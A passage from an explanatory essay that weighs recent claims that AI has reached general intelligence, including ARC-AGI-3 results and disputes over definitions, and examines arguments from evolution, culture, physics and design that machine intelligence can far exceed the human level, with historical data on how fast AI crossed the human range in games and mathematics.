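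The same model produced both scores, but the adapted setup let it carry more from one move to the next. In the standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the earlier part of a long game so that Astra could build on it. This raised scores more than extra reasoning did. Across the six available levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, but never below 96% in the adapted one. ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should succeed in the standard setup. That seems a little harsh, since human players don't have to forget their reasoning after every move.

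ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person solves them all. In one game from its own data, reported in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, two of the ten players listed completed all six levels and three completed only one. An earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online forum post, argues that the human score listed as 100% should have been about 53%.

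ARC-AGI-3 allows a better comparison. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who didn't finish the level, so an ordinary member of the public would do worse than this baseline. ARC Prize says it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games.

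ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Counting actions also leaves out what a player learned before the game began. That prior experience matters under Chollet's definition, and Astra had far more of it than any of the 500 people.

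### What "human-level" means for an uneven machine

All these results show uneven abilities, which researchers often call "jagged". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists more of the scores OpenAI reported for Astra: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office procedures. These percentages are not directly comparable, because 41% on a hard test may be more than a skilled person would get. But the general pattern of strength where answers are easy to check and weakness where goals are vague agrees with the rest of the evidence.

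People's abilities are also uneven, though much less so than those of AI systems. An employer can safely assume that someone with a doctorate in chemistry remembers what happened last week. That assumption fails for an AI system with similar knowledge of chemistry, so "human-level" could mean at least three things.

It could be the **average** of the machine's abilities, so that strong mathematics makes up for a poor memory. The total of 57% is an average of this kind, and it depends on the weight given to each ability.

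An AI's level could be judged by its weakest important ability, as in the engine analogy. An AI might then stay below human level for years while beating everyone at nearly everything else. By the time its last weakness reached the human standard, making it the first AGI, it would already be far beyond humans in most respects. A forecaster who uses this definition should give a later date for AGI and a much shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence.

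A test could instead measure the **useful work** a machine does, however it does it. A client doesn't care whether an accountant remembers a file or looks it up, and by the same standard a model with no lasting memory can rely on its old notes if they are good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They predicted that the notes would fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Current agents often finish a skilled person's day of software work, so the "days" part of that prediction already looks doubtful. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reasonably concludes from Astra's two ARC scores that testers should grade the whole system of model, memory and tools rather than the model alone.

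### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in Nature that large language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they begin by rejecting requirements that no person meets, such as knowing everything or being able to do every cognitive task. They also argue that a machine doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's disability took nothing away from his intelligence, and that occasional falsehoods don't rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories.

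Chen and colleagues then set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test study at the same university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes medal-winning performance at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we require no more than this of other people.

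Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses an even less demanding standard. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put into words. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so an early chatbot could be general without being very good.

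Company leaders also declared the arrival of AGI when OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, in a post that also mentioned how many Nvidia processors had trained the model. 虎嗅网 includes Elon Musk among those announcing AGI, but he only forecast that AI should be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI as an extremely ill-defined term.

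These statements have less contractual weight than they would have had a year earlier. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again, replacing the expert panel's verdict on AGI with fixed dates in 2030 and 2032. Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era at no cost to Microsoft. The statements are still good publicity for companies that sell AI models and chips, but they add no evidence to the test results.

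In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't establish the flexibility that AGI originally meant. Companies can train models on questions like those in the tests, and those models may then do poorly when conditions change slightly. They describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

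That study is good evidence that matching answers can hide an important difference. Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite AI's modest economic gains, but slow adoption could explain those just as well. They played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques applied to sometimes obscure problems. That is hard to maintain now that AI has proved far more famous theorems.

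Alfredo Vannacci objects on different grounds in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to Nature. He argues that people have to infer human intelligence from behavior because nobody fully understands how the mind works. Engineers, he says, do know how a language model works, and its behavior can be explained by its predicting the next piece of text, without bringing in intelligence. But engineers can know a model's training objective without knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen, one of Chen's coauthors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Vannacci's rule also has the odd consequence that people would stop qualifying as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

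In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the case for AGI's arrival to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. This is the same dispute Searle raised earlier, about whether machines have minds rather than what they are able to do.

### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on exactly what Astra can and can't do. Salvaggio and Chen would still disagree, as would Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser interviewed. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. He and Agüera y Arcas both know how much the models read, but they differ over whether "general intelligence" should depend on it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes the same view of the question in Nature, arguing that "human-level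 intelligence" is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on which human the definition compares it with. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel has spent decades in AI research. A machine that could do most of what he can, and faster, would be well above the median adult, so his complaint makes sense only if AGI has to be better than that.

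Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues expect different results on whether a model's skill holds up when the task differs from the test, whether a system with notes and tools can learn a job over several months, and whether it recognizes when it has too little evidence to answer. The ARC games are a start, but they cover only short, closed problems.

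Gary Marcus, a coauthor of both the reply to Chen and *A Definition of AGI*, has also helped make the dispute easier to settle. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and specified that an AI's ability to do at least eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Even people who object to the list can check whether an AI meets that threshold. The AGI Society points out that Huang and Brockman named no definition, test or threshold.

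## Arguments that intelligence can far exceed the human level

A test that compares machines with people can show that a machine has reached the human level, but not how far intelligence can exceed that level. If people are already close to the highest intelligence possible, strong AI would add many more minds about as intelligent as ours, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would never arrive. Several writers have argued that people are far below the limit. Some of their arguments show only that greater intelligence is possible, while others address how much greater it could be or how useful the extra intelligence would be.

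### A scale with Einstein near the left

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used to draw two diagrams of intelligence in his lectures, both of which appear in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that extends far to the right, leaving room for much greater intelligence. He puts the two humans so close because they have the same brain parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* also argues that intelligence can far exceed the human level, which it calls a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that depends on such things as how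 large a skull fits through the birth canal.

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. His written answer relies on the planet-sized brains of science fiction, though he admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

Hofstadter had a point, because the diagram compares designs, and a small change in design can make a large difference to what a brain achieves. Bostrom himself relies on this when he observes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate people from other apes. By the same reasoning, a slight difference between two human brains might make a large difference to what they can achieve in physics. The diagram gives good reason to think that human brains occupy only a small part of the space of possible brains, but it can't show how far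 ability rises in the rest of that space.

It also ranks every mind on a single scale, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly criticizes IQ tests. He thinks they measure abilities suited to modern institutions, and notes that herders in northern Namibia need others, such as navigating open country.

Machine intelligence could far exceed the human level even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A machine that did better than people at every kind of task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. The weighting matters if the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, or if someone wants to know how far ahead it is. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that great superiority in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and gives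 the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the conquistadors owed much of their success to smallpox and local allies.

### The argument from evolution

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* excerpts, Bostrom wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". We filled that niche, he thought, because we got there first. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

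1. Starting a technological civilization takes some minimum level of intelligence.
2. Our ancestors approached that minimum gradually, from below.
3. Once they reached it, civilization followed too quickly for evolution to make them much cleverer.
4. So people are probably still close to the minimum.
5. There is no reason to expect the minimum for starting a civilization to be the maximum possible, so there is probably room above us.

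The dates give premise 3 some support. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes rough figures from the economist Robin Hanson that put the appearance of animal brains at about 600 million years ago, humans at 2 million, farming at 10,000 and industry at 200. On that scale, farming and industry came almost immediately after humans. But Yudkowsky elsewhere puts the age of our own species at about 100,000 years, which leaves some 90,000 years in which people with modern brains didn't farm. This delay suggests that farming required more than modern brains.

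Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level. It provides no estimate of how far, because a species can be near the minimum and still not far below the maximum.

A commenter at Econlib reaches the same conclusion from differences among living people, arguing that intelligence varies with brain size, so a mind with ten times as many neurons should be far above the observed human range. The link is real, but it is weak evidence for such a large extrapolation. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence, which would account for 9% of the variation (0.3² = 0.09), and he warns that childhood nutrition and other factors could explain part of the correlation. A larger brain also doesn't guarantee greater intelligence, since sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours but have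 not developed physics.

### Whether culture did the work

In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations rather than from clever brains. They call a connected population a "collective brain". Several people independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. Pacific islands with larger populations had richer tool technology, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023).

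In the podcast interview *Joseph Henrich*, Henrich told Dwarkesh Patel that stranded European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had normal human brains but lacked the local knowledge. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and human brains have been shrinking for the past 10,000 years, the period in which civilization arose. In *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, a review of Henrich's book, Collins (2016) adds that a trained chimpanzee often beats people at remembering the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen, though he leaves open whether chimpanzees match us in raw brainpower.

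This seriously weakens the evolutionary argument. If a civilization needs enough people in contact with one another, a species could have well over the minimum brainpower and still wait tens of thousands of years for its population to grow. That would explain the wait before farming, and premise 3 would fail. The difference between a chimpanzee's achievements and ours would also be a poor guide to what a better brain could do alone.

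Individual brains still matter in Henrich's theory. He and Muthukrishna say our ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years because bigger brains were better at learning from others. Good teaching has not enabled any chimpanzee to learn calculus, and Yudkowsky says no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output.

Patel argued that if collective brains drive progress, as Henrich's theory holds, AIs should have an advantage. They could pass on everything they know by copying, without eighteen years of childhood, and their population could grow as large as the hardware allowed, so their collective brain should be enormous. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he worried that a population of identical minds might have too few of the copying errors and chance meetings that led to many inventions.

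Henrich and Muthukrishna also warn that a population can be too well connected, because everyone adopts the first decent solution and abandons the alternatives. For example, electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, then almost vanished for a century after Ford's Model T. Patel suggested running many different variants of an AI organization at once, and Henrich liked the idea. His theory therefore suggests that the number and variety of AIs may matter more than how clever each one is, but it does not imply that people are near the limit of intelligence.

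### The argument from physics

The physical argument doesn't depend on history. Its premises are these:

1. How fast and how large a mind can be depends partly on its physical components.
2. Electronic components can be far faster than neurons, and no skull limits their number.
3. A machine can, in principle, run processes at least as good as those in a human brain.
4. So machine minds can be far faster and larger than human ones.

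Most of the numbers come from a part of Bostrom's book that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The figure for the brain's power use comes from Yudkowsky. The chip in the last row is an Nvidia H100, which AI companies install by the thousand.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | At most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
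| Signal speed | At most 120 meters a second | Up to 300 million meters a second |
| Largest volume in which any two parts can exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic meters | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | No fixed limit short of very high physical ones |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one chip |

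A nerve signal traveling at 120 meters a second covers 60 centimeters in 5 milliseconds. If signals must cross the brain in that time, the largest possible brain is a sphere 60 centimeters across. A human brain has only about an eightieth of that volume. The skull, the birth canal and the energy that brain tissue uses must have stopped its growth long before signal speed could.

The switching rates differ by a factor of ten million, but a neuron may combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, while a transistor just turns on or off. The supplement that mentions the conquistadors makes a generous allowance for this by assuming that it takes a thousand transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion steps a second, the machine could still do the work of a million spikes a second in sequence, against about a hundred for a fast neuron, so it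 would think 10,000 times faster.

Slow neurons also limit the kinds of thinking a brain does well. Bostrom points out that anything a brain does in less than a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once, which helps with recognizing a face but not with long multiplication, where each step depends on the one before.

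The brain is energy-efficient compared with today's chips, but Yudkowsky compares it with the physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power some 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Yudkowsky assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each is active about once a second. The limit would then allow 70 million erasures per synaptic event. A brain-like device could run a million times faster on the same 20 watts and still have about 70 erasures available for each event. He had trouble finding good data on synaptic activity, and the highest figure he found, ten events a second, would leave only about seven.

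These numbers are the best evidence that AI could far exceed the human level, at least in speed and size. They don't measure the quality of thought, which premise 3 covers. Fast hardware does little for that quality without the right software. Ordinary processors had operated at billions of cycles a second for about twenty years before any program running on them could hold a decent conversation.

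### The argument from design

A mind that exists as software would have other advantages, even if it ran no faster than a brain:

1. Its developers could copy it exactly, experiment with changes to it, and attach memory that doesn't fade.
2. People can do none of this with their own brains.
3. So a program that began as the equal of one able person could soon do much more than that person.

Copying is the simplest of these advantages. Raising and training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, and the process has to be repeated for each new one. Once a company has a program that works as well as a good engineer, it can run as many copies as its computers can hold. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their new knowledge every hour, although he notes that they would have to store memories in a common format. He also expects copies that share a goal to avoid much of the bargaining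 and rivalry that slow human organizations.

People can hold only about four or five items in working memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps take up. He also suggests that programs could have specialized machinery for engineering or business strategy, as people have for vision. A large part of the brain handles vision, so seeing feels effortless, but geometry feels hard because we have to use general-purpose thinking.

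Present AI has only some of these advantages. Companies already run exact copies of a model in huge numbers. Developers can retrain a model, but they don't understand its workings well enough to edit its reasoning as they would ordinary code. GPT-5's weakest ability was lasting memory, which ought to come easily to software. Copying also has a drawback that Bostrom's list leaves out. If one copy misreads a set of instructions, the others are likely to misread it in the same way, so checking its answer against theirs won't help much.

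The design argument shows how machines could get far more work out of human-level ability. Editing might also raise the ability itself, but how far depends on whether better designs exist and how hard they are to find.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

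A tax lawyer whose mind ran 1,000 times faster than normal would finish a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours. If she never slept, she could think about a client's question for a full calendar year, 8,760 hours, in under nine hours. But if she had to email the client for a missing document and the reply took an hour, the wait would feel to her like six weeks.

Adding minds is a less flexible improvement than speeding one up. One person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible because some tasks can't be divided. Yudkowsky therefore expects faster or larger brains to help more than additional ones, and better-designed brains to help most. He calls this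 ranking informal, and Henrich's evidence about large and varied populations counts against putting numbers last.

Quality is the hardest form of superintelligence to imagine. The usual comparison is with animals, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra. Bostrom argued that a system with any one of the three forms could eventually build systems with the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. If so, a machine that thought like a human but far faster could lead to one that thought better, provided that better thinking is possible.

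### Deutsch's universal explainers

LeCun considers human intelligence too specialized to be called "general". The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds almost the opposite view, that people can already understand anything that can be understood.

David Deutsch argues that humans and AGIs have the same intellectual range. He gives his reasons in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, and in a 2022 interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*. He argues that a brain, like a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Hardware therefore differs only in speed and memory, and people can add both, as they already do with pencil and paper. Deutsch rejects the objection that some ideas are closed to us, as quantum theory is to a chimpanzee. He thinks this amounts to saying that part of the world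 has no explanation, which he likens to believing in the supernatural.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults fell into the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said yes in principle, because a difficulty this common must come from what people have learned, not from faulty hardware. Patel then cited studies of identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured feature of how parents treat children could produce this correlation. That is possible, but the feature would have to work in much the same way in separate families, and he didn't say what it was.

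The dispute about twins matters less than it seems, because Deutsch accepts that minds with the same range differ hugely in what they achieve, whether the cause is genes or upbringing. Programs differ in the same way. Two methods can both sort any list, but for a million names, one that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good one makes about 20 million. A machine could likewise have the same range as us but find explanations 25,000 times more efficiently.

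Commenters on the forum post question the claim about range. One argues that a mind with limited memory can't take in an idea too large for it, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another returns to Searle's Chinese room and says that if Einstein needs his pencil, the understanding may belong to Einstein and the pencil together. This commenter grants that a person with enough added brain hardware might come to understand anything, but doubts that they could explain it to an ordinary person.

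If Deutsch is right, humans can eventually understand any truth, and people with the right implants could one day keep up with machines. Without implants, people could not keep up with a machine that thought as humans do but a million times faster. It could do 2,400 years of thinking, the span from Socrates to Turing, in about 21 hours. Such a machine would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, and Deutsch's argument does not rule it out.

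### What extra intelligence could achieve

In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brainpower arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Both claims concern how useful greater intelligence would be, and a mind can be far above the human level and still be limited in what it can do.

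Some problems remain hard at almost any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about ten days of accurate forecasts, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Some computational problems have a similar limit. With the standard exact method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities, each extra city at least doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more cities.

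These limits are real, but they also apply to people, and most goals can be achieved without overcoming them. A delivery company can use a route 2% longer than the shortest possible one, and programs find such routes quickly. An engineer can build a roof that withstands any likely storm without knowing when one will come.

Experiments are a more serious limit. Suppose a project takes a human researcher 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results. A mind 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two hours but still waits 10 days, so the project goes only about ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work is thinking and the thinking goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Fitting a century of progress into five years requires a twentyfold speedup, which is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than 5%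 of the original time. Mathematics may well meet that condition, but medicine is very unlikely to, because a trial may have to follow patients for years.

However, a better scientist might spend less time waiting by needing fewer experiments, running more of them at once, or replacing some with simulations. Yudkowsky thinks an ideal reasoner would have needed far less evidence than even Einstein did, though nobody knows how much less.

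There is also evidence that each new discovery takes more effort than the last. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reports counting important advances on four different lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output stayed flat. The commenter blames poor organization, since no one can read more than a small fraction of what other scientists publish. A physicist in the same discussion thinks the problems themselves have become harder. The first paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake of it and a few wires. Within several years, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets and destroying the base beneath them.

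Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study that gives the physicist some support. In American records from 1880 to 1940, more populous counties produced more patents per person. If crowding were the main problem, they would more likely have produced fewer. The lists of great discoveries may also exaggerate the decline, because they have room for only so many entries per generation. The figures describe what happens when a field adds more people of the same kind, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if it added better minds, which no field has been able to do.

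To illustrate what is at stake, Yudkowsky imagines human engineers who double the speed of computer chips every 18 months and are then replaced by programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this literally, since factories take time and physics sets limits. The calculation also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. When Kurzweil heard the argument, he suggested off the cuff that the work might get harder as fast as the engineers got better. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, every doubling takes 18 months. If it needs four times as much, the doublings take 18 months, then 36, then 72, so progress keeps slowing even though the engineers think faster.

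## How quickly machines have passed through the range of human ability

Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts the village idiot right next to Einstein, seems to imply that a machine that reaches the first level should reach the second almost at once. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, called this argument "superficially plausible" and said it predicts that AI would cross the range of human ability "in a blink", without spending years as an employable but limited worker. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example in which AI takes ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's and ten more to reach an average person's, then matches Einstein the next day.

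Machines have already gone from novice to champion level at several tasks, so it is possible to check how long they took.

### Dating the crossings

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, looked for several dates in the history of each task. The two most important are the year a program first matched a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best human. The time between them is how long machines took to cross the range of human ability.

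| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 |
| Recognizing images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, so a lead of 400 gives about 91%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a beginner at about 800 and gives the human record as Magnus Carlsen's 2882. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when Rybka, at 2902, became the first program rated higher than any human. It doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning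 one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player.

The starting date is much less certain. The rating of 800 for a 1957 program comes from a book that gives no source, and another chart puts a program above 1000 in about 1950. But even if the start moved by ten years either way, programs would still have taken about four decades or more to cross the human range.

Between 1957 and 2006 the best programs gained an average of about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020, when the top rating reached 3558, they gained about 47 a year. The comparison is rough because programs earn these ratings mostly by playing one another, but it shows no sign that progress sped up or stalled near the human level. Crossing the human range took a long time because the range was wide compared with a year's progress.

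Programs took about thirty years to cross the human range in Go, starting in 1987, but from 2015 their progress was as fast as the diagram predicts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because programs seldom entered human tournaments. In 1997 the best program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, no program had ever beaten a professional on even terms. The following March, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one.

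The evidence for draughts is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* cites a rise in IBM's share price, after shareholders saw a program play, as one sign that the program had reached beginner level by 1956. The 1994 date for passing the human level rests on a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. Thirteen years later, in 2007, a Canadian team worked out how either side can always force a draw, so no better result can be guaranteed from the opening position. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives a crossing time of about two decades, shorter than for any of the board games.

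Image recognition is the exception. In the ImageNet test, a contestant names up to five categories for a picture and is right if the correct one is among them. AI Impacts staff and a few friends took the test for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The median error rate of the five people was 19%, and a program had beaten that in 2012 with 15.3%. The expert standard was one person who had studied the categories and made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 pictures. A program reached 4.5% in 2015. With that many pictures, the standard error of the expert's score is about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the program's lead, so 2015 may be slightly early. The expert was also not equivalent to a world champion, since nobody trains for years to sort pictures into a thousand categories, and someone who did might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

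The method needs human scores at both ends of the range, and these are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to give dates for more crossings, but the plan changed, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts.

### Why many crossings were slow

The board games are evidence against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's diagram, in which human brains are similar, so they perform similarly, and machines should therefore cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* rejects the inference from similar brains to similar performance, because harmful mutations could make a brain work much worse while barely changing its design, as breaking a random part does to a machine. A small difference in design therefore doesn't imply that engineers can easily turn a poor machine into an excellent one.

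The way early programs played chess also explains some of the delay. A reader of Slate Star Codex points out that they checked every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If a position offers about 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing. Even if computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes almost ten years, because 30 is nearly five doublings. Real programs skipped many hopeless lines, so they improved faster than this, but exponential growth in hardware still produced only gradual growth in skill. AlphaGo did so well partly because it had learned which moves were worth considering.

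Few people were working on these problems, either. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and the first Go program was part of Albert Zobrist's thesis. A large company backed AlphaGo. It is hard to say how much of Go's thirty years were due to the game's difficulty and how much to the small number of people working on it.

Board games may also separate people unusually widely. Alexander compares a weak chess player to a child whose powerful computer can run only the building game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is very slow despite the computer's power. Similarly, the human brain evolved for other purposes, and a weak player may be able to use very little of its power for chess, while a master has learned to use much more. Beginners would then be close to the worst possible play, and most of the scale would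 lie within the human range.

Alexander saw a problem with this explanation. Driving relies on vision and movement, which brains do well, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. He suggested that the cars were far better than people at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice, so their average happened to fall within the human range. Today's AI has similarly uneven abilities, which makes it hard to grade.

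The average crossing time also depends on the choice of tasks. Another reader noted that people stage contests against machines only when both sides have a chance, and nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. AI Impacts concedes that most of its cases are board games and that it had not properly investigated arithmetic. Electronic computers could multiply long numbers faster than any living person almost as soon as engineers built them. Including many tasks like that would make the average much shorter.

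### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the most important recent case, and AI passed through the human range there far faster than it did in chess. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best pre-university students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated the problems into a formal language for the systems, which then spent up to three days on a problem. The students had no such help and only two sessions of four and a half hours.

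A year later, DeepMind's model read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI's model got the same score. Five students did better, with full marks. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores for their AI systems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that seven of that year's 666 students also got full marks.

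The International Mathematical Olympiad can't measure ability beyond a perfect score of 42, and its contestants are teenagers. FrontierMath is harder, though its problems also have known answers. The best AI score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

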